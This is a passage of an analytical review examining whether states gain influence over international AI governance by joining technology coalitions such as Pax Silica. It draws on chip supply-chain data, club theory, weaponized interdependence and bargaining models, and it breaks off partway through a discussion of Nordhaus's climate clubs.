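# How membership of technology coalitions shapes influence in international AI governance

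## What technology coalitions are and how influence can be recognised

A technology coalition is a group of states that coordinate on access to a technology, its supply or the rules for it. Some coalitions are based on a treaty, others on a declaration with no legal force. Governments have founded or adapted many of them for artificial intelligence since 2019. The newest deal with the physical inputs, such as chips and computing power, needed to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

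Natorski (2025) observes in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments, companies and international bodies have adopted hundreds of guides and frameworks, but only a handful of states work continuously in the most important initiatives. Those states also tend to be the ones with chips, money and laboratories. The question is whether membership of a coalition gives a state any influence over AI beyond what these resources would have given it anyway.

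### The supply chain and who controls it

An AI model is the end product of a long industrial chain, and a few suppliers control nearly all of the supply at most of its steps. A step is a chokepoint when its suppliers are so few that they can cut others off.

The chain begins with minerals. Chips and the equipment around them need small amounts of metals such as gallium and germanium, and of the rare earths, a family of metals used in strong magnets, among other things. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), China refines over 90% of the world's gallium, graphite, manganese and rare earths. The IEA's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks* reports that China accounts for about 60% of the mining of magnet rare earths, but over 90% of the refining and almost 95% of permanent magnet production, so the chokepoint depends more on processing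 capacity than on where the ore is found. In April 2025 the Chinese government put export controls (legal rules that require a licence to send specified goods, software or technology abroad) on seven heavy rare earths. Some carmakers outside China cut or paused production, the IEA reports, and gallium in Europe now costs around five times the Chinese price.

Chipmakers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon, to make the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. According to MacroPolo, one machine takes about 18 months to build. A state that loses access therefore cannot quickly regain it by buying new machines. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a commercial briefing, notes that allied export controls bar exports of EUV machines to China.

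Most companies that design AI chips pay a foundry to manufacture them. Taiwan's TSMC held a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) puts its nearest rivals, South Korea's Samsung and China's SMIC, at 5.9% and 5.4%. These shares cover all types of chips, including older ones used in cars and appliances. For the advanced processes used to make AI chips, the research group Epoch AI puts TSMC's share at roughly 90%.

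An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Three companies make it. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) reports that SK hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, and notes that these figures add up to 101%. The investment bank Bernstein estimates from export statistics that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, in Korean). Which of the two leads hardly matters for a study of states, since both are South Korean.

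Most of the processors are American designs. WireScreen puts Nvidia at about 85% of AI accelerators and AMD at about 6%, and Google and Amazon design chips of their own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that these four companies consumed nearly all the world's HBM in the second half of 2025, along with some 80 to 85% of TSMC's capacity for packaging memory and processor together. American designers cannot build without Taiwanese and Korean suppliers, and those suppliers have few other customers of that size, so each side depends on the other. One reason the suppliers have so few alternatives is that American export controls also restrict what Korean companies can sell to China. New controls closed the Chinese market to Samsung's HBM after it shipped an estimated seven million stacks there in December 2024 alone.

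Shares are harder to measure for data centres, which supply the compute (the specialised processing capacity used to train and run models), and for models. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of $763 billion for total American investment in AI, against $97 billion for China and $46 billion for France and Germany together. That estimate is nearly two years old, and investment is at best a rough proxy for who has working machines. American companies build the strongest models, and Chinese companies build the closest competitors. Kerry and colleagues treat the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, built on openly available models, as the kind of development that could reshape AI governance, because a state that can build on published models depends less on permission from others.

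No state controls the whole AI supply chain. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, sees this as an advantage for middle powers, which can have far more leverage at one step than their size or diplomatic weight would suggest. The Netherlands, home to ASML, is the obvious example. But a government can use a company's market share as leverage only if it has the legal power to stop exports and is willing to accept the lost sales. Using that leverage can also weaken it. Liu's own example is Japan, which restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019. South Korea responded by building up domestic suppliers.

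### Four kinds of coalition

Governments have formed several kinds of groups around this chain and the models at its end. The groups differ mainly in what they produce and in their entry test, the condition a state must meet to join.

Rule-making bodies produce principles, standards or treaties about how people may develop and use AI. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted a framework convention on AI in 2024. The convention binds the states that ratify it.

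Export-control groups agree on which goods should need a licence. The 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, keep common lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses. They change the lists by consensus, and each state then grants or refuses licences under its own law.

Supply-chain partnerships try to secure inputs and steer investment among their participants. Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025 through a non-binding declaration, covers minerals, energy, chips and AI infrastructure.

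Other organisations are open to every state, and the United Nations is the clearest example. In 2024 its General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, which started the process of creating a scientific panel on AI. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a newer intergovernmental body in Shanghai whose founding agreement dates from July 2026, competes for the attention of the same states.

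Political scientists describe the contrast between the UN and smaller coalitions as one between multilateralism and minilateralism. Natorski uses the classic definition of multilateralism, in which three or more states coordinate under general principles that apply to a whole class of actions, regardless of who is acting. Minilateralism is cooperation in a small group chosen for a purpose. Kerry and colleagues expect the deepest cooperation on AI among like-minded economic and security allies, and think wider groups will have less common ground to work with. A seat at the UN is easy to get but may carry little weight in any one decision, because nearly two hundred governments have to accept the text. Seats in a small group are scarce, which gives power to whoever allocates them.

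The categories overlap. Pax Silica is a supply chain partnership, but in June 2026 the State Department published a statement on AI regulation under its name, so by then the partnership was also producing something like rules.

### What it means to belong

A member has a standing place in an organisation and usually a vote, or a veto where decisions need consensus. A signatory has put its name to a text, which may or may not give it a place in an organisation. An observer may attend meetings, and sometimes speak, but does not take part in decisions. A guest attends a particular meeting at the host's invitation and has no right to attend the next.

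News reports blur these terms. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* lists the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates among the states that signed at the launch, with Taiwan, the EU, Canada and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich democracies) as guests. Particle News' *US and partners sign Pax Silica to build trusted AI supply chains* says the Netherlands and the Emirates attended without signing. The second version is almost certainly right, because it matches the timeline in *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) by ITIF, an American technology-policy think tank. The timeline lists seven original signatories, namely the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. According to that list, the founding text of this chip coalition was signed by neither the Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker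 ASML, nor Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC.

Any count of Pax Silica members also needs to specify which text they signed, because the signatories differ between texts. Pax Silica had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reports that ten states signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration on safeguarding sensitive AI technology, in November. At least fifteen of the August signatories were therefore not among them.

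Whether a text is binding is a separate question. A treaty creates legal duties, but in general only for states that ratify it after signing, and only once it enters into force. A declaration creates political expectations, which a government can ignore without breaking the law. Non-binding texts can still have serious effects. The Wassenaar Arrangement's lists have no legal force of their own, but they apply to exporters once participating states copy them into national law, and a treaty with vague duties might change less than that.

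### Recognising influence

People who write about these groups often use "influence" to mean something like standing or prestige, which nobody can measure. A narrower meaning is more useful. A state has influence to the extent that it affects four things an outsider can observe:

- the text of rules, which a researcher can check by comparing a state's proposals and the successive drafts with the final wording;
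- decisions on who gets in, where the evidence is who proposed a candidate, who objected and what happened;
- the terms of access to technology, such as licence conditions, quotas and prices;
- the policies that other states adopt, meaning laws and budgets that would have looked different otherwise.

A state can have a great deal of one of these kinds of influence and none of the others. China's mineral controls changed the terms of access for European buyers, an effect visible in the price of gallium, and China needed no coalition to do it. But the price of gallium isn't evidence of whether China can get its wording into a treaty.

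A long list of members establishes none of the four. For example, 35 countries had signed the June 2026 Pax Silica AI statement by August. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. If the United States drafted the statement and thirty governments dropped plans for strict AI laws in order to sign it, American influence was large. If those governments never had such plans, they were endorsing what they already did, and American influence was close to nil. The list of signatories would be the same in both cases, and it does not show whether any country other than the United States changed the text.

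### The selection problem

Coalitions choose their members and often admit states that are already powerful. Even if a researcher measures influence properly and finds that members have much more of it than outsiders, that difference alone does not show that membership increases influence.

A small model makes the difficulty exact. Let a state's influence depend on its power (chips, money, laboratories) and on whether it is a member:

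influence = a + b × power + c × membership

Here membership is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, and c is the quantity of interest, what membership itself adds. If nothing else affects influence, the average gap between members and outsiders is

c + b × (average power of members − average power of outsiders)

Suppose four invented states have power 8, 6, 2 and 1, and each has influence exactly equal to its power, so that a and c are zero and b is one. If a coalition admits every state with power above 5, its members have an average influence of 7 and outsiders 1.5. The gap of 5.5 comes entirely from differences in power, though it could be mistaken for a large effect of membership.

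Admission raises the same difficulty and should be considered separately from membership. Being admitted might make investors or other governments trust a state more before it has attended any meetings. Membership then gives the state a seat, access to documents and a vote. Either could matter without the other, and the invented example would look the same if neither did.

The bias can also arise when a coalition selects members for shared values. It admits states that already agree with it, so their later laws will resemble one another whether or not any member persuaded another. The bias can also make membership seem less useful than it is. A state that depends heavily on others for chips has a strong reason to join but little to bargain with, so a coalition full of such states would make membership look useless even if each of them had gained something.

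Researchers can partly address this problem. They can compare one state before and after it joins, which holds its size and alliances roughly constant, though a growing chip industry may bring a state both admission and influence. The record for Pax Silica is also very short. Its oldest signatures are a year old, and legislation usually takes longer than that. Researchers can also compare states that barely met the entry test with states that barely missed it. This works well when entry depends on a number, such as an income threshold, but badly when it depends on an invitation.

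Cases where a participant's power does not match its membership status are rare but useful for judging whether membership itself adds influence. Taiwan is the best example. It makes most of the world's advanced chips but attended the Pax Silica launch as a guest, presumably because most governments do not recognise it as a state, rather than because of its capability. If Taiwan has as much say over access to chips as would be expected from its chip production, that would be some evidence that signing adds little influence. It would still be a single case, and no other chipmaker is comparable to Taiwan's TSMC.

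### Chronology

- **May 2019.** The OECD adopts its Recommendation on AI, an early set of principles agreed between governments.
- **October 2022.** The United States begins to require licences for exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- **November 2023.** Governments at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, China's among them, sign a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. A network of national safety institutes grows out of the meeting.
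- **September 2024.** The Council of Europe opens its AI convention for signature, and the UN General Assembly adopts the Global Digital Compact.
- **April 2025.** China puts export controls on seven heavy rare earths.
- **October 2025.** China announces an extension of its controls to foreign-made products that contain Chinese rare earths or rely on Chinese technology. It later suspends the extension until November 2026.
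- **December 2025.** Seven states sign the Pax Silica Declaration.
- **June 2026.** The EU signs, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The State Department publishes the separate AI statement and its signatories in the same week.
- **July 2026.** States sign the founding agreement of WAICO.
- **November 2026.** Ten states sign the San Francisco Declaration. It provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

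## Theory: why control of a scarce technology attracts partners

Most explanations of why states form coalitions around a scarce technology come from research on other subjects, such as swimming pools, messages between banks, and patents. These theories explain fairly well why a state would want to join a coalition, but they explain much less about whether joining gives it any influence. Several imply that influence goes to whoever controls admission.

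### Clubs and the best size of a group

A good such as bread is purely private because one person's use leaves less for everyone else, while a good such as national defence is purely public because everyone can enjoy all of it at once. Most goods fall in between. In *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), the economist James Buchanan asked how many people should share a good of that kind.

His example is a swimming pool that costs more than it is worth to any one person, so nobody builds one alone. If several people share the cost, each pays less but has less room to swim. A member wants the group to grow until the saving from one more person just equals the loss from crowding. Buchanan writes this as

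u_N / u_r = f_N / f_r

where N is the number of members. The term u_N is the change in a member's satisfaction when one more person joins, f_N is the change in what that member pays, and dividing by u_r and f_r converts both into money. Both sides are normally negative, since a newcomer makes the pool more crowded and the dues lower. A condition of the same form sets the size of the pool. The two have to hold together, because a larger pool has room for more swimmers.

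Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose a pool costs 3,600, the members split the cost equally, and each values an empty pool at 1,500 but loses 100 for every other member. Each member's net gain is then

1,500 − 100 × (N − 1) − 3,600 / N

One person alone would lose 2,100. In a group of three, each member gains 100. Each gains 400 in a group of six and 100 in a group of twelve, so six is the best size. If crowding reduced each member's gain by 25 per member instead of 100, the best size would be twelve. Without crowding, adding members would always increase each member's gain, as with a purely public good.

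The best size of a technology coalition therefore depends on what its members share. When they share a fixed output of AI chips, each new member with large orders makes the others wait longer. New members hardly burden the others in an agreement to withhold chipmaking machines, and each one that makes such machines removes a possible supplier for the target, though a country that makes none adds little. Pax Silica more than tripled its signatories within about eight months, which on Buchanan's reasoning suggests that signing gave a country no claim on a scarce supply of chips.

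A club also has to exclude people who do not contribute. Marciano (2021), in *James Buchanan*, a history of the idea, quotes Buchanan describing his theory as one of "optimal exclusion" as well as of inclusion. People hesitate to share costs if they expect outsiders to benefit for free. Buchanan looked to property law to exclude free riders. Export controls keep outsiders from getting chips and machines, but nothing does the same for a model once its developer has published it for anyone to download.

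Marciano shows that Buchanan also wanted members to pay different amounts according to how much they valued the good. States can contribute money, energy or minerals, or adopt the policies the leading member prefers. A state that badly needs chips and has little else to offer would then give up influence to get them.

Buchanan's theory cannot predict which states a coalition will admit, because he assumes in his diagrams that all potential members are identical. He also limits the theory to people who join for the costs and benefits, not for company. A coalition would count against the theory if its members kept admitting states that reduced the members' supply of something scarce and gave them nothing in return.

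### Networks and the power to cut others off

No member of Buchanan's club has power over the others. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) describe how a shared network can give one government power over the rest, and they call this weaponized interdependence.

A new bank or website tends to connect to whichever intermediary already has the most connections, a service becomes more useful as more people use it, and firms at the centre learn more than firms at the edge. Connections therefore concentrate in a few hubs, which are hard to leave because a user who switches alone loses contact with everybody who stayed. Every hub sits in some state's territory, most often that of the United States, and the government there can exploit it for foreign policy, even though the businesses that created it did not intend this. The government can read what passes through the hub, which Farrell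 and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can watch everyone else. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

To force a hub's operators to hand over data or refuse customers, a government needs jurisdiction over the hub, domestic law that authorizes this, and an agency to apply that law.

Farrell and Newman's main case is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. In 1992 an international anti-money-laundering body asked SWIFT for access to its records, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury concluded that it could subpoena them. Resistance was especially hard because SWIFT kept a copy of its data in Virginia, and it secretly supplied the Treasury with records for years. In 2012 a US Senate committee adopted language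 threatening SWIFT with sanctions, the EU banned messaging services for listed Iranian banks, and SWIFT disconnected them. Iran's foreign minister later made ending the ban a top priority in the nuclear talks, and lifting it became a key part of the deal. The ban therefore influenced another state's policy, though Iran was under other sanctions at the same time.

The internet is their contrasting case. By one estimate, 70% of the world's web traffic passed through Amazon's servers in Northern Virginia. American agencies collected enormous amounts of data from companies, but the government had few legal means of making those companies shut other countries out. Successive administrations also believed that an open internet served American interests, so the case does not isolate the effect of missing legal powers. Farrell and Newman use both cases, in which the United States is the leading actor,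 to check whether their theory is plausible. The cases show that the mechanism can work, but not how often it does.

Market share gives a rough idea of where a country might be able to use a chokepoint. In *How to Fight an Economic War* (2026), Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that controlling a chokepoint requires a near monopoly, not just a market lead. One of his examples is the dollar, which features in nearly 90% of foreign exchange transactions. Farrell and Newman treat oil as the opposite case because buyers can choose among many sellers.

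According to the theory, states have a reason to form coalitions when the hubs lie in several countries, as they do in chipmaking. No government can then close the network alone, and a state that controls one of the hubs should have a real say over the terms of access. SWIFT's later history casts doubt on this expectation. After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and threatened new restrictions, SWIFT removed key Iranian institutions despite EU resistance, citing the stability of the financial system. SWIFT is headquartered in Europe, but this gave Europe a part in the decision only as long as it agreed with Washington.

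The theory would be weaker if a government closed a hub it had no legal authority over, or if a target lost access to a near monopoly and carried on much as before.

### Techno-blocs: governments and companies together

Farrell and Newman treat companies mainly as tools of governments. Weymouth (2025), in *Digital Disintegration*, begins with the companies' own power. He uses the term "digital warlords" for the few chip companies, cloud providers and model developers that control the inputs to AI and also write rules. Nvidia's programming interface, CUDA, has become the usual standard for AI development, and OpenAI decides through its licence terms who may use its best systems and how.

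Governments need this technology for their armies and administrations, but depending on a few firms for it exposes them to risks. Social media companies shape what voters see, armies can put commercial models to military use, and digital firms move profits to wherever taxes are low. International organisations offer little help. Trade law disciplines states but does not effectively constrain firms, and its distinction between goods and services makes little sense for a robot running a language model.

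So governments act on their own, with export controls, digital taxes, rules on where companies store data, and bans on foreign platforms. Weymouth argues that they soon reach a limit, because compute, talent, energy and capital are spread across the world and even a powerful state lacks some of them. To get the rest, they form techno-blocs, alliances that include both governments and leading firms. Governments contribute inputs or relax barriers, and firms contribute technology in return for markets, resources and predictable regulation.

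A state's offer to partners depends on its resources. The United States and China use trade policy to secure AI inputs at home and keep them from rivals, which Weymouth calls AI mercantilism. China also builds cloud infrastructure abroad, and Weymouth cites a count of 97 Chinese cloud zones in 37 partner countries. The United Arab Emirates agreed to adopt American security standards, finance infrastructure and supply cheap energy in return for Nvidia's leading chips. The EU has few dominant AI firms but a large market, so it makes compliance with its laws a condition of entry.

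A state may belong to several blocs, perhaps one for compute and another for energy or regulation. France is inside the EU's regulatory bloc and promotes an alternative to both American and Chinese dominance, while an Emirati investment fund helps to pay for its data centres. Belonging to several blocs ought to strengthen a small state, because it can threaten to take its money or energy elsewhere. Yet Weymouth also expects a hierarchy, with a few states and firms at the frontier and everyone else in a subordinate role. Both can be true if the blocs share suppliers, since a state in three blocs that all run on Nvidia chips still has only one source of chips.

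Weymouth bases his interpretation on examples and does not compare bloc members with states that stayed out. He concedes in a note that many blocs form among existing allies, though he thinks the capabilities of firms such as ASML and Tokyo Electron also shape who aligns with whom. His account would be hard to defend if governments built successful AI coalitions that gave firms no role, or if having a firm like ASML did not affect how likely a country was to be sought as a partner.

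### Founding a rival body

*Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014) starts with a group of states that dislikes an existing organisation's rules and cannot change them from inside. Scarcity is not part of this starting point. The group has to put up with the rules unless it has an outside option, meaning another body it could use or found. With such an option, it can threaten to leave, and the old organisation would normally adjust. Sometimes the organisation does not adjust, because its other members doubt the threat or someone with a veto blocks the change.

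The dissatisfied states may then move the issue to a different organisation (regime shifting) or set up a new one with conflicting rules (competitive regime creation). Founders can keep a new body to their liking by admitting only states with similar preferences. Morse and Keohane's examples include the International Renewable Energy Agency and the Proliferation Security Initiative, a group of states that cooperate to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction. Powerful states could often act alone, but they have reason to prefer a group because it brings them support and legitimacy.

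One case of regime shifting shows the link between access and rules more directly than anything else in this literature. In the 1980s American companies wanted stronger patent protection abroad. Developing countries resisted in the World Intellectual Property Organization, where each country has one vote, so the rich countries moved the subject into trade negotiations. Developing countries expected those talks to deal mainly with counterfeit goods, but eventually had to choose between accepting a draft on intellectual property and losing the tariff cuts that came with the new World Trade Organization. They accepted the draft in 1994, almost word for word as the trade secretariat had written it.

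In this case, control of access gave the states that held it influence over the text of a rule. The states that joined got lower tariffs and a seat but had little effect on the wording. They joined partly because staying out had become worse, a mechanism that bargaining models formalize. The United States had also threatened trade sanctions, so the tariff cuts can't fully explain the outcome.

*Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* gives another reason to found a rival body, even one that achieves little. Founding one takes considerable resources, which shows that the founders are serious, and the older institution may then accommodate them. On that view, WAICO could increase China's influence by prompting concessions from existing institutions, even without producing a rule of its own.

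Morse and Keohane say they offer a concept rather than an explanatory theory, which makes their account hard to refute. A rival body would still fall outside it if the founders had been content with the existing body or could easily have reformed it.

Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), a Cambridge group, argue in *Pragmatic pluralism* that power over AI governance lies in convening the discussion, and they doubt that it requires scarce technology. They analysed 327 policy documents from 2015 to 2024 by the African Union, the G20, the Pacific trade forum APEC and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. They found that ASEAN works with American, Chinese and Indian initiatives at once so that no single power dominates, and that all four forums give priority to the same ten themes. But shared themes are weak evidence of influence, because the forums might have arrived at them separately.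 Communiqués also do not show whether hosting a debate got anyone better terms for chips.

### Does using a chokepoint destroy it?

Farrell and Newman think that heavy use of a hub drives others away from it. They argue that a state stays in a network only while the benefits exceed the costs, which can be put as an inequality. A state stays if

V − p × L > S − C

where V is the value of the hub to it, p the chance that somebody cuts it off, L the loss if that happens, S the value of a substitute and C the cost of building one. Each use of the chokepoint raises p for every state that thinks it could be next. The American decision to bar the Chinese firm ZTE from its supply chains, for instance, appears to have led the Chinese government to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers. Small Wars Journal's *Economic War Comes of Age* (2026) reports the same warning from Fishman, who thinks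 overuse could erode the foundations of American power.

The damage can begin before anyone uses the chokepoint. In the 1970s the bank that became Citibank was developing its own messaging system, and European banks and American competitors built SWIFT as an alternative, partly because they feared depending on that system. In 2014, when Western governments had only threatened to disconnect Russia from SWIFT, Vladimir Putin said the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on". Holding back might therefore preserve less leverage than it seems to, if other states already expect to be cut off.

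Erosion also seems to be slow. In 2016, four years after the Iranian banks lost access, SWIFT still served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and Farrell and Newman themselves call the process gradual. A forecast of eventual decline without a date can't be proven wrong, so the useful test is how untargeted states and customers respond. If states that were never targets spend more on substitutes after each cut-off, the argument gains support. If a government uses a chokepoint repeatedly for ten years and untargeted customers neither leave nor invest in alternatives, the argument is wrong, at least for that technology.

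Farrell and Newman, following an earlier argument by the political scientist Daniel Drezner, hold that the United States is most likely to lose its position through the defection of its allies, because West European states control hubs of their own or could build them. This gives a coalition a purpose that club theory does not cover. A believable promise of access lowers p for the members, who then have less reason to build substitutes that outsiders could also use, though a non-binding declaration is a weak promise of that kind.

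### Whose leverage is it?

If companies hold the leverage, a seat among governments may be worth little. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, leaves open who holds it, defining weaponized interdependence as a condition that any "actor" can exploit. Farrell and Newman attribute the leverage to governments with jurisdiction over the hub, while Weymouth describes the leading firms as largely beyond government control.

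Most of the evidence on cutting others off favours Farrell and Newman. SWIFT resisted regulators but gave in once a government with the necessary legal powers insisted. Even in Weymouth's account, American export rules determined which countries could buy the best chips from Nvidia, one of the most powerful companies he calls warlords. If a company openly defied its own government's ban on supplying a country and got away with it, that would support Weymouth's view.

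A government can stop a sale by refusing a licence, but it has far more trouble getting a company to expand production or to build a data centre where the company expects to lose money. A coalition can therefore promise to block access more confidently than it can promise to provide it. If a member's companies are at the bottom of Nvidia's waiting list, membership may not move them up.

### Do shared values matter once access is the prize?

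Scholars differ on how much shared values and preferences matter in these coalitions. Buchanan leaves fellow feeling out of his theory, and Weymouth describes techno-blocs as pragmatic and often illiberal. The Emirates, a monarchy, obtained advanced chips by accepting security standards and offering money and energy. But Morse and Keohane expect founders to select states with similar preferences, and Farrell and Newman quote a French parliamentary report that attributes Europe's tolerance of American pressure to "shared democratic values and indeed economic interests".

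These positions overlap, because a government's values can be evidence of how it will behave. A state may think a government with similar politics is less likely to cut off its access or pass its technology to a rival. If that is why values matter, a state should be able to make up for different politics with inspections, security rules or deposits, as the Emirates partly did, but such guarantees would not be enough if values matter for their own sake.

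States that offer a coalition either scarce technology or shared politics, but not both, can show whether access or values better explains its membership. The Netherlands and Japan cannot, because both are democracies and American allies that also make chip equipment. If a coalition regularly admits the technologically capable states and turns the politically friendly ones away, access explains its membership better than values do. The opposite pattern would count against both club theory and the techno-bloc account.

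## Bargaining models: what a new member does to everyone else's power

When a state joins a coalition, it changes the bargaining power of the existing members. Game theorists can calculate this change exactly in simple cases. Because the inputs are usually guesses, the calculations are useful mainly for showing which facts would matter.

### Counting who is needed

The standard tool is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes it as an advance evaluation of a player's prospects in a game with several players. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, calls it a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". To find it, imagine the players arriving one at a time, credit each with whatever the group gains at that moment, and average over every possible order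 of arrival:

share of player i = sum over all groups S without i of [s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of players, s is the number in group S, and v(S) is what that group can achieve on its own. The fraction with the factorials is the probability that exactly the members of S have arrived before i.

Suppose three states, U, N and J, each sell an advanced machine. An outsider can buy it from any of them, so they can deny it to outsiders only if all three refuse to sell. Let v be 1 for a group that can enforce the denial and 0 for any other group. The three states can arrive in six orders, and in each order all the credit goes to the state whose arrival makes the denial enforceable. That is always the last state to arrive. Each state is last in two of the six orders, so each has 1/3 of the power.

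Now the three admit K, which makes a lens that J's machines cannot work without. K can replace J, because J has nothing to sell if K withholds the lens. Denial now requires U, N and either J or K. The four can arrive in 24 orders. J completes the group only when U and N are already there and K is not, which happens in two orders, U-N-J-K and N-U-J-K. J's share is therefore 2/24, or 1/12, and K's is the same. U completes the group in the six orders where it arrives last, and in four where it arrives third (N-J-U-K, J-N-U-K, N-K-U-J and K-N-U-J). U's share is therefore 10/24, or 5/12, and N's is the same.

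| Situation | U | N | J | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U, N and J must all refuse | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | – |
| K joins and can replace J | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| K joins and all four must refuse | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| U can enforce denial alone, and nobody can without U | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

U and N gain power without acquiring anything new, while J loses three quarters of its share. K adds nothing to what the group can do, so its admission only redistributes power. If admission requires consensus, J will block K, and the others could win J's consent only by giving J everything they stood to gain. If a majority is enough, K gets in. J and K can recover part of J's loss by agreeing always to act together. They then count as one player with 1/3 of the power, or 1/6 each if they split it evenly.

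The result depends on what K makes. If K sells a rival machine, outsiders can buy from K until it joins, so the embargo does not work and U, N and J have equal shares in it. Once K joins, all four must refuse to sell, and each has a 1/4 share. If a coalition wants to obtain a technology rather than withhold it, a second maker of the same product makes the first easier to do without. For example, a coalition that wants to withhold high-bandwidth memory needs both South Korea and the United States, since both have a manufacturer. A coalition that only wants to buy it could in principle manage with either, although the American market share is small.

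In the last row of the table, U completes the group in every order, so it has all the power. The United States comes closest to that position when its export rules apply to foreign-made goods.

In voting bodies too, existing members can gain from an enlargement. Brams and Affuso (1976), in *Power and size*, called this the paradox of new members and found instances in the American Electoral College and the European Community's Council of Ministers. Luxembourg had one vote of 17 in the original Council, where a decision needed 12. Every other member had two or four votes, so any combination of their votes was even, and Luxembourg's single vote could never turn 11 into 12. After Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973, Luxembourg had two votes of 58, and a decision needed 41. Its share of the votes had fallen, but it could now decide a vote, for example when the four largest members, with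 40 votes between them, were the only others in favour. Montero (2010), in *The Paradox of New Members in the EU Council of Ministers*, derives the paradox from a bargaining model rather than from counting orders. She finds that a majority of members would have favoured the 1981 enlargement even if they had been dividing a fixed budget. In laboratory experiments where volunteers bargained over a fixed sum, earnings changed in the same direction but differed considerably from the calculated shares.

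### Joining because staying out got worse

The Shapley value treats every order of arrival as equally likely, but actual coalitions have founders, who usually settle the terms before others arrive. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber developed a theory of what founders can do to everyone else.

Suppose a state values having no coalition at 3 and membership of a proposed coalition at 2, so it refuses to join. Other states form the coalition anyway, and as trade or technology starts to flow mainly among them, the value of staying out falls to 1. The state now joins, because 2 is better than 1, but it is worse off than before the coalition existed.

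Gruber calls the founders' ability to bring this about "go-it-alone power". It requires that the founders gain even if nobody follows, and that their cooperation leaves those who stay out worse off. If the founders needed the reluctant states, those states could all refuse and keep their payoff of 3. In *Globalization and Political Conflict*, Gruber (2001) writes that the losers choose between a bad option and "an even worse alternative", because the winners have made it impossible to go back. The theory also depends on the founders staying committed. Gruber notes that the United States, unlike most countries, could stop economic integration by changing its mind.

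In the same example, once the coalition exists, the state will accept any offer worth more than 1, so founders who first offered 2 could offer 1.1 and the state would still join. It has therefore lost most of its influence over the terms of access before it becomes a member. If a rival supplier offers it something worth 1.8, the founders have to offer more than that.

In *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon*, Gruber (1999) uses the North American Free Trade Agreement as his main case. He argues that the Mexican and Canadian governments joined an arrangement they intensely disliked, although nobody had bullied them into it. This dislike is hard to establish, however. Mexico's government had itself asked for talks, which fits a defensive motive but also fits the ordinary explanation that Mexico expected to gain. The developing countries that accepted the 1994 rules on patents are perhaps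 a clearer example, since they had resisted those rules for years. In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, a review of Gruber's book on the subject, Rosecrance credits him with new insight into why states join such institutions, but disagrees with his explanation of why institutions have become stronger and more numerous.

A willing member that moved from 1 to 2 and a reluctant member that moved from 3 to 2 sign the same text, so observers can distinguish them only by what they said and did before the coalition existed.

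### Nordhaus's climate club

Outsiders in Gruber's example lose as a side effect. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposes to penalise them deliberately.

Nordhaus studies free-riding in climate agreements. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to others. In a simplified model, he calculates that countries acting separately would set an average carbon price of about 12% of the efficient one. Voluntary treaties raise that price only slightly. The more countries join, the further the agreed price rises above what each would choose alone, and the more each would save by leaving. With identical countries, only groups of two or three are stable.

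Members of the proposed club would each keep a minimum carbon price at home, such as $25 per ton of carbon dioxide. They would also put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus used a 15-region model of the world economy to test 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices with tariffs from 0 to 10%. He looked for coalitions that no region or group of regions would want to change by joining or leaving.

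Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At $12.50 or $25, tariffs of 2% or more brought in every region. At $50, a 5% tariff achieved over 90% of the possible gains. At $100, some regions stayed out even at the highest tariff, because cutting emissions that far cost them more than the penalty. Nordhaus works through the American decision for a club of the other rich countries with a $25 carbon price (billions of 2011 dollars a year):

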